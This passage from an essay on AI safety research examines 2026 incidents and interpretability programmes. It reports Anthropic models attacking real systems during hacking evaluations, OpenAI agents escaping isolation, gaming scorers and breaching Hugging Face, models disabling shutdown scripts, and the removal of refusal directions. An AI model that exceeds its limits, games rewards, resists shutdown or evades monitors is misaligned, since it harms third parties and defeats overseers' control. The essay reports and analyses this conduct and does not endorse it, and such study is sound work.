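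Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point about biological weapons, since most of a terrorist's questions would be about general biology. A propagandist could likewise ask for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context himself. They therefore want most defences against misuse to be outside the model, such as email scanners and account monitoring. Several hundred requests from one account can reveal a purpose that no single request does.

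Narayanan and Kapoor make this argument mainly about misuse and say it applies less strongly to accidents. They also allow exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which they say a model should refuse to produce in any context. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that the best place to intervene is sometimes the model and sometimes the system around it. The disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor don't consider work on models useless. Their argument is strongest when harmful and harmless requests look alike, and weaker when a user openly asks for an attack or an agent can read the page behind the link.

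The people who control a model can misuse it too. A developer could train a model to refuse harmful requests, but an employee or a thief with the same control could remove the refusals. Better-behaved models can also be more useful to attackers. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that its new model broke out of test environments less often and was better at finding security flaws. Fewer escapes make accidents less likely, but skill at finding flaws could help anyone who wants to break into a computer.

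### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during hacking exercises. Each exercise told the model to find a piece of secret information on a fictional company's network. The prompt said that the model had no internet access, but Anthropic and an outside partner had left a connection open by mistake. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how differently the models behaved:

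- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional one. It recognised that the company was real but carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious package on a public software registry, and 15 real systems installed it. Early on, the model had reasoned that this would be wrong if the internet was real, but it then convinced itself that it was in a simulation.
- An internal research model broke into a company's application, concluded that the company was real, and stopped.

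Anthropic first judged these incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Six weeks later, it revised that view in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), admitting that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. It now blamed both the open connection and two dispositions of the models, which interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue and were willing to risk harm to finish a task.

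To separate dispositions from set-up, researchers can keep the model the same and change its situation. Anthropic did this by replaying parts of Mythos 5's run with small edits:

| Change to the replay | What Mythos 5 did |
|---|---|
| Stronger signs that the internet was real | Said the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from 11%, but acted outside the exercise about as often |
| A plain statement that the target was live on the public internet | Never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so |
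| A reminder of the exercise's limits just before it acted | Stopped in 90% of replays |
| The same reminder three turns earlier | Stopped in 40% of replays |
| No reminder | Never stopped |

Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece on its own, the copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly done so for about 1%.

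Researchers can also keep the situation the same and change the model. In a simulated exercise based on the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. A separate incident at the UK government's AI Security Institute is further evidence of a disposition, because the testers had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the model tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project. When Anthropic replayed the run from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, and three other models did so 0% to 13% of the time. Mythos 5 also continued after testers told it that the target was a real person unconnected with the test, so a plain warning doesn't reliably stop it.

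The set-up and oversight were also at fault. The prompts in the first three attacks didn't say which systems were out of bounds. Anthropic had turned off the safeguards it normally runs with released models, and it says one set of them would have blocked all three attacks. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it admits that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, noted in a letter that the earliest of the three attacks had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic later found a fourth attack that had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

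It makes little sense to ask what share of the blame belongs to the model. In a simple case,

chance of harm = chance the model tries × chance nothing stops it

Harm occurs only when a model attempts a harmful action and nothing stops it, so reducing the chance of either lowers the risk. If a model attempts the action 80% of the time and there is no barrier, the chance of harm is 80%. Using a model that attempts it 30% of the time lowers the chance to 30%. Keeping the first model but adding a barrier that fails one time in 100 lowers it to 0.8%.

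A developer with full control could have removed Mythos 5's recklessness, but the connection would still have been open. Even a model that behaved exactly as its developer chose could attack a stranger if its instructions were false and set no limits. Opus 4.7 came close to this. It assumed the real company was part of the exercise, and it went ahead much less often in replays hinting that nobody had authorised the attack.

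The investigation also shows why developers want better explanations. Anthropic's interpretability tools gave only weak evidence that Mythos 5's statements didn't match its internal state, and the company trusted the model's written reasoning more than that evidence. Anthropic found no single cause in the model's training.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Barriers are less reliable when a model searches for ways around them. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit flaws in software. The agents got past the controls meant to isolate them, set up a message board and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data.

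OpenAI let Redwood Research's chief scientist and two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, examine the records for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents' instructions allowed only one way of solving each task. Many agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was not allowed but joined to help the group, while a few refused.

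OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists four dispositions that contributed to the incident: cheating for reward, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. A training run that contributed to the main model had rewarded sophisticated cheating, which became more common during the run.

The set-up encouraged these dispositions. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident were among those 198. The agents also lacked the standing instructions and software that OpenAI uses in ChatGPT. In a later test, OpenAI found that adding these could cut a model's tendency to break into infrastructure more than 100-fold. The strength of a disposition therefore depends on the set-up, so no one could predict a model's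 behaviour everywhere from its weights alone.

OpenAI also had knowledge that it didn't use. It had built monitors that read models' reasoning but wasn't running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. One internal team had seen an agent using a message board in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in July didn't know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such warnings.

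The evidence about dispositions is better than the evidence about oversight. Wijk and colleagues had agreed not to examine OpenAI's safeguards, its investigation or how the behaviour arose in training, so public information about these comes mainly from OpenAI. Their own findings are also limited because they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records. Copies of that model had taken part in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that it could have misled them.

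The two accounts also differ about the agents' motive. OpenAI emphasises that they were looking for answers, whereas Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Hiding the answers better would do little to stop agents that wanted to fool the scorer. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to ask whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause. Better knowledge of how training shapes a model would help investigators answer these questions.

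### Knowing about a danger and releasing anyway

Anthropic had a similar problem in training. By spring 2026 it was producing training tasks faster than it could check them for ways a model could cheat. It stopped all changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the tasks for repair. But in some cases its automated monitors found a flaw and human reviewers dismissed it as a false alarm.

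Competition can make it rational for a company to ignore a warning it believes. Suppose a developer knows that releasing a model a month early adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster that would cost society 1,000 units of money. The expected cost to society is 10, but if the developer would have to pay only a tenth of the damage, its own expected cost is 1. If a month's delay would cost it 5 in lost sales, it makes more money by releasing early, even though it has predicted the risk correctly and the result is bad for everyone else.

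Companies can resist this pressure. Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their training after the incidents. But the harm had already happened, and neither company could make a competitor pause too. Anthropic distinguishes between one company putting safety before speed and coordination across the industry, which it says would need a mechanism that outsiders can verify.

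Outsiders need independence to verify anything. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review for METR. It did neither, and they did not change their conclusions. But if a company does veto a review, the public may never learn that the review existed. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend outside testing because a developer that finds a form of misuse it can't prevent has to admit to releasing a dangerous model, so it may prefer not to look.

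### The cost of publishing what researchers learn

Findings about how networks work can also make AI more capable, as μP did by reducing the computation needed to tune large models. Potts gives several examples from interpretability. In one, researchers investigated why an alternative type of language model performed poorly, using simple tasks based on induction heads, which continue patterns from earlier in a text. The model had trouble recalling earlier words and comparing them with later ones, so the researchers designed a version called H3 that could do both.

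In another case, researchers noticed that image models were using unimportant patches of a picture, such as blank background, to store information for their calculations. They gave the models extra positions, called registers, for this purpose, and the models improved. Potts also says that close study of how models represent word order helped developers build models that can handle much longer texts. None of these changes was designed to make a model safer.

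Other findings make safeguards easier to remove. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues showed that refusals in 13 open chat models depended largely on a single direction in their activations. When the researchers removed it, the models seldom refused harmful requests but kept most of their other abilities. People soon used this advance in understanding to produce versions of open models that don't refuse. Arditi and colleagues argued that publishing the finding added little risk because people could already remove refusals by cheap retraining. The finding also showed developers that their safeguards were fragile.

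The case against publishing is that findings can't be taken back once they are out, and that they may improve capabilities before they improve safety, as Soares expects. A safety team might need years to turn an explanation into a reliable safeguard, while a competitor could use the same explanation to improve its next model. But if findings are kept secret, outsiders can't correct mistakes in them, auditors and small developers lose access to useful methods, and a large company can still use its own findings to build more powerful models.

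The arguments are stronger for some findings than for others. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest judging the release of a model by how much risk it adds to what people can already do, and the same test works for research. A method for detecting deception may offer little to someone building a faster model, but a more efficient design offers a lot. The test is harder to apply to basic research, because the people who discovered induction heads could hardly have known that their work would lead to H3. Researchers can also publish selectively. Anthropic released the record of Mythos 5's attack so that others could check its analysis, but withheld records of the other incidents to protect the organisations affected.

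### Whether "understanding" should include people and institutions

Someone who thinks understanding is enough might reply that the understanding in these examples was too narrow, because Anthropic didn't understand its test environment and OpenAI didn't understand its reporting lines. On this view, a full understanding of AI would also cover users, companies and governments, and anyone who had it could make AI safe.

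The reply is correct that people should study all these things, and Leveson would agree, but it defends the claim by changing what "understanding" means. The original claim was that knowledge of networks would let people control them, and experiments on networks can test that. If every accident shows that somebody failed to understand something, no accident could count against the new claim. The new claim also supports research on company management or fraud just as well, so it gives no special reason to fund interpretability.

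Even the wider kind of understanding would not always be enough. The developer in the release example could understand its model, its customers and its competitors perfectly and still make more money by releasing early. A regulator with the same understanding would still need the legal power to make the developer wait.

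## Which research programmes are basic science

The same-research claim is that the work that best advances understanding also best advances safety. To test it, we need to know which work aims mainly at understanding, and team names are a poor guide. For example, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and would use whatever method worked on a chosen safety problem. The team agreed that this was broader than mechanistic interpretability and said it didn't much care about the label.

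### Telling science from engineering

The best way to tell basic science from engineering is to ask whether the researchers count an explanation or a score as success. Suppose a team halves a model's rate of deception but can't say how. An engineering team could move on to another fault, but a team doing basic science would still have to explain the result. A team that discovered exactly why the model deceives people, but couldn't stop it, would have succeeded at basic science but not at engineering.

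How widely results are meant to apply can also help identify basic science. A scientist who studies one network hopes to learn about networks in general, while a developer who repairs a model may not care whether the repair works on any other. But engineers also like methods they can reuse. The fixes that Chen and colleagues' agents found worked on larger models too, although no one had explained them.

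Engineers can usually say when they expect to use a result, and basic scientists usually can't. This criterion is the weakest of the three, because the answer depends on how urgent people think the problem is as well as on the research.

| Programme | What counts as success | What should carry over to other models | When researchers expect to use it | Immediate aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious interpretability | A full account of how a network computes its outputs | Methods, and mechanisms that recur | Years from now, if ever | Basic science |
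| Pragmatic interpretability | A better result on a chosen safety task | Mainly methods | Now, or within a year or two | Engineering, with some exploration |
| Developmental interpretability | An account of how data and training form a network's structure | The theory | Years from now | Basic science |
| Learning mechanics | Laws that predict the course of training | The laws | Now for some settings, later for behaviour | Basic science |
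| Computational mechanics | An account of what a good predictor must remember | The theory | No date | Basic science |
| Agent foundations | Theorems about ideal agents | The theorems, if real systems resemble the agents | No date | Basic science |
| Safety evaluation | An accurate measurement of one model | The tests, but not the results | Before the model's release | Engineering |
| Alignment training | A model that behaves better | Part of the recipe | In the next model | Engineering |

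The last column leaves out motive. Most people in the programmes marked as basic science hope to make AI safer, so Stokes would probably call their work use-inspired basic research.

Some rows are easy to fill in from researchers' own descriptions of their work. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes the field's aim as completely specifying a network's computation, perhaps as explicitly as pseudocode (a program written in informal steps). The Anthropic alignment team's web page, *Alignment*, describes alignment training as developing methods, environments and datasets that make Claude helpful, harmless and honest.

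Safety evaluation is harder to place. Evaluators produce scores, but their job is to measure a model accurately rather than to raise its score. I call this engineering for lack of a better word, because the measurement usually serves a decision about one model. Evaluators can still make discoveries, as when Betley and colleagues came across emergent misalignment while testing something else.

### Computational mechanics

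The physicists James Crutchfield and Karl Young founded computational mechanics in the late 1980s, long before today's language models. The field studies how much of a system's past you have to remember to predict its future as well as possible. Two pasts belong to the same "causal state" if they give the same probabilities for everything that could follow.

Suppose a source writes 0s and 1s but never two 0s in a row. After a 1, either symbol is equally likely, and after a 0 the next symbol is always 1. However long the record gets, you only need to remember the last symbol, so there are two causal states. The last symbol is 1 two-thirds of the time, and the memory you need is the entropy of the two states:

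−(2/3) log₂(2/3) − (1/3) log₂(1/3) ≈ 0.92 bits

Prediction is harder when the source has a hidden part. Imagine a dealer who tosses one of two coins. Coin A lands heads 80% of the time and coin B 20%, and after each toss there is a 10% chance that the dealer secretly swaps them. If b is your probability that the dealer is holding coin A, then after seeing heads you should revise it to

b′ = 0.8b / (0.8b + 0.2(1 − b))

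and then allow for a swap:

next b = 0.9b′ + 0.1(1 − b′)

The number starts at 0.5 and rises to 0.74 after one head and 0.84 after a second. After a head followed by a tail, it is 0.43. You have to keep track of this number to predict well, even though you weren't asked about the coins.

A language model is in a similar position, since it is given a writer's words but not the writer's thoughts. The theory suggests that a network trained only to predict the next symbol should come to represent beliefs about the hidden part of the source. In 2024 Adam Shai, Paul Riechers and colleagues tested this on small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They used a source with three hidden states, so each belief consists of three probabilities and can be drawn as a point in a triangle. For this source, the points form a fractal.

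Shai and colleagues first worked out the fractal from the theory. They then trained a network on the source's output and found a linear map from the network's activations to the triangle that reproduced the fractal. With another source, some beliefs give the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for later ones. The network represented these beliefs differently too, although the information was spread over several layers.

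This is good evidence for the theory, because the experiment could easily have failed. But the researchers knew the hidden states in advance, and nobody can list the hidden states behind human writing. Like a probe, a linear map can't show whether the network uses the information. To apply the theory to safety, someone would have to find out which beliefs a large model represents without already knowing the source.

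### Agent foundations

Researchers in agent foundations use mathematics to study idealised agents, usually without reference to neural networks. They ask, for instance, how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself, or about mathematical claims it hasn't had time to check. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) began much of this work. Wentworth's repair of the good regulator theorem belongs to the same tradition.

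One of its best-known problems is how to design an agent that lets people switch it off. Suppose an agent gets 10 points for finishing a task and none if its operators switch it off first, which it thinks is 20% likely. If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect 0.8 × 10 = 8 points. If it loses 1 point for the effort of disabling the switch, it can expect 10 − 1 = 9 points by doing so, and it will disable the switch even if it has no fear of being switched off.

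The obvious fix is to give the agent points for being switched off. If this reward is also 10, the agent gets 10 points for leaving the switch alone and 9 for disabling it. But the agent now gains nothing from a working switch, so if it loses half a point by maintaining the switch, it will let the switch break. A reward of 12 is worse, because the agent then scores highest by getting itself switched off. In 2015 Soares, Yudkowsky and colleagues analysed several more careful fixes and found none that met all their requirements.

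The example shows that difficulty in switching off a capable agent could come from how such agents are designed, and not just from a fault in one model. Testing today's systems could not establish this. But today's language models don't clearly maximise any fixed score, and nobody knows how closely future systems will resemble the theory's ideal agent. MIRI has since turned mainly to public communication and policy, because its leaders doubt that the theory will be ready in time.

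### DeepMind's year on sparse autoencoders

Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, told Robert Wiblin in an interview recorded in July 2025 that he no longer saw a path to deep and reliable understanding of what AIs are thinking. He had come to think that interpretability was likely to help moderately, rather than having a small chance of helping enormously.

The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which it judged by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activations from a given number of features. Perfect reconstruction would have been extremely valuable, but nobody could say how valuable it was to reduce the error without eliminating it. Nanda and colleagues write that in the first six months they learned little about whether autoencoders could do what they had hoped.

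They learned more by trying the autoencoders on particular tasks. The results were mostly unfavourable in tests on unfamiliar data and in tests on making models forget things. The autoencoders did better at finding things nobody was looking for, such as a model's representation of whether it knows facts about a person. Other researchers were similarly disappointed. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that different teams' maps of the same model conflicted, and that features with apparently clear meanings turned out to be vague.

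Nanda and colleagues concluded that researchers need a proxy task, a measurable task on present models that shows progress towards a goal they can't yet test. One example is finding an objective planted in a model. A proxy can mislead, and they warn that a lie detector could score perfectly by catching only models that write "I should lie now". Researchers may still explore freely, but the team aims to see signs of success within about two weeks. It suggests dropping a project that can't produce a result on any proxy task.

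They also recommend trying the simplest method first. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems on a computer and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished. This looks like the behaviour of the ideal agent with the switch, but the model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown mattered more. When the researchers told it that the shutdown took priority, it always complied, and they ended the investigation without looking at any activations. Other researchers later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted even after such an instruction, so confusion may not explain every case.

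Simple methods were enough for Gemini because its reasoning was readable and the researchers could test their explanation by changing the prompt. The result is weaker evidence about a model that hides its reasons, and it offers little evidence about agent foundations, which studies agents that pursue their goals much more consistently than Gemini did.

The team accepts that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much of it there should be. They argue only that researchers already do too much of it because the work is enjoyable. This is hard to judge from the field's record. Suppose an ordinary project is always worth 1, while a speculative one has a 1% chance of being worth 200 and is otherwise worth nothing. The speculative project is worth twice as much on average, but there is about a 90% chance that ten of them would all fail. A poor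 record is some evidence against basic science, but weaker evidence than it seems if the gains come from rare successes.

### The objection from discovery

Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, objected in the discussion of the post that asking for a route to impact steers people away from important discoveries. In a deliberately provocative example, he asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them, and considering only plans that would pay off within ten years.

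Ngo later said he had conflated two kinds of work he is sceptical about. One mainly produces evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders, and the other uses engineering to make models better aligned. He wants more people to do a third kind, which he calls science. It might reveal something fundamental about intelligence, and it would let us know in advance that a solution will work. He thinks ambitious interpretability tried to do this, and that pragmatic interpretability aims at engineering but may drift into persuasion. He thinks engineering could reduce the risk, but only if we get lucky, and that it could also do harm.

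Rohin Shah, who also works on safety at DeepMind, replied that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from the approaches Ngo called engineering. Others agreed that partial measures could reduce the risk a great deal without anyone "solving" alignment. Shah added that "engineering" here included much of what people would normally call science, such as a lot of academic work. So the disagreement is partly about labels and partly about whether safety methods have to be reliable before anyone uses them, or whether developers can improve them as they go.

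Knowing in advance, as Ngo wishes to, matters most for failures that can't be undone. But researchers may not gain that knowledge soon. So far, they have come closest with proofs and near-complete explanations for tiny networks.

Another commenter pointed out that curiosity had driven much of the progress in AI and so had helped create the danger. Ngo answered, much as Soares has argued, that with deep learning, researchers stopped trying to understand thought and pursued measurable performance instead. He conceded that such a story is easy to construct in hindsight.

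### Galileo's telescope

David Bau, whose laboratory produced the ROME method for editing facts, gave a different defence of basic research in *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025). He compared interpretability to glassmaking in Venice. In 1600 the glassmakers of Murano were grinding glass into spectacles, which let people with poor sight keep reading and working. In 1609 Galileo made his own telescope and improved its magnification from about three times to 20. He showed the Venetian senators ships that were still hours away, and they doubled his salary. He then pointed the telescope at the sky, where it had no such practical use, and discovered the moons of Jupiter.

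Bau values using interpretability to detect deception, but he thinks its most important use is helping people keep learning and understanding things in a world full of AI. His case for curiosity doesn't depend on either use. He argues that, for the first time, people have a second example of intelligence, one they can take apart to ask what thinking, belief and meaning are. Those questions would be good reasons to study networks even if doing so made nobody safer.

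A reader objected that Galileo hadn't been idly curious, since he had long been trying to settle whether the Earth went round the Sun. Bau agreed and revised the essay. The corrected example supports curiosity guided by a large question, which is closer to what DeepMind recommends than the original example was. Galileo's discovery became useful about 70 years later, when French surveyors used the eclipses of Jupiter's moons to correct the map of France around 1680. A safety funder who expects powerful AI within a few years could value such research and still decide not to wait that long for it to become useful.

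### Two scoreboards

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 blog post, argues that DeepMind's approach serves neither aim well. Its author imagines scoring methods separately on how much researchers learn about a model and how much they improve a chosen result. A method can do well on either without doing well on the other. If projects continue only when they improve the result, the author expects people to stop asking separately whether they have learned anything. Interpretability researchers would then put extra effort into working with a model's internals, compete against less demanding methods that ignore them, and abandon the projects that were teaching them most.

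The author's example is the natural-language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use to describe activations in words. Nobody can trace which part of an activation produced which part of a description, and the description may include thoughts that aren't there. The author concludes that the tool fails as an explanation and may also fail as a safety method. The first conclusion is fair, but the second is too pessimistic so far, because the tool has already helped AI agents find a planted objective.

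DeepMind's post also contains the reply that a proxy task can test understanding directly. If you think you know how a mechanism works, you can predict what an untried intervention will do and check whether you are right. Scoring those predictions rewards explanation, and many scientists would call such a test an experiment. The critic's worry is stronger when the score is a reduction in deception or sycophancy, since trial and error can produce that as well as understanding can.

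The same project can be judged both on its use for safety and on what it teaches researchers about models. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) started from the claim that single neurons are easier to interpret than researchers had thought, and tested whether this helps with safety. The neurons they chose generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so the study would have looked like a modest failure if judged only on detection. But the neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. They also helped to show that most of the "unlearning" methods tested seem to hide dangerous knowledge instead of removing it.

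### Laboratories and funders in late 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team, which led the attempt at full understanding for years, has moved in the same direction as DeepMind's. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that over the past year the team has put more effort into research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team looks for misbehaviour that models don't mention in their written reasoning and investigates the causes of incidents. It also continues some basic science on how models think and generalise.

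Lindsey's reasons come from what newer models do. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, reading a model's written reasoning, which was enough to explain Gemini's behaviour, will work less often. So the need for near-term results is also a reason to look inside models, though not necessarily to explain them fully.

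According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic is also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, on top of dozens it had already moved. By the criteria above, this work is mostly engineering.

The ambitious side has also had some encouragement. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* describes an October essay by Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who argues that networks seem opaque largely because of bad tools and a failure of imagination. In 2023 he interpreted only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. With modern AI tools, he now thinks that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. Nanda replied that a complete picture is still hard to guarantee, because a neuron with an innocent meaning could be part of a dangerous plan when it fires together with another.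 GPT-2 XL is also tiny by present standards. But if AI tools have made neurons this much easier to explain, the field's record from 2024 is a poor guide to what it can do now.

In February 2026 Goodfire raised $150 million, at a valuation of $1.25 billion, to design models using interpretability. Its investors presumably expect products, so the money supports basic science only where Goodfire thinks explaining how models work will lead to better ones.

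Public and charitable funding allows more theoretical work. The Alignment Project, a fund created by the UK's AI Security Institute, covers subjects including game theory, cryptography and computational complexity. It had more than £27 million available by February and awarded its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers much smaller grants of up to $50,000 in computing credits for work on open models. It lists understanding why alignment fails alongside practical aims such as making models safer to release.

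OpenAI gave the Alignment Project $7.5 million for research it might never use. OpenAI says progress may depend on breakthroughs that change the alignment problem itself, so someone should support theoretical and "blue-sky" work that would still matter if today's main methods stopped working on larger systems (Business Today, *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*).
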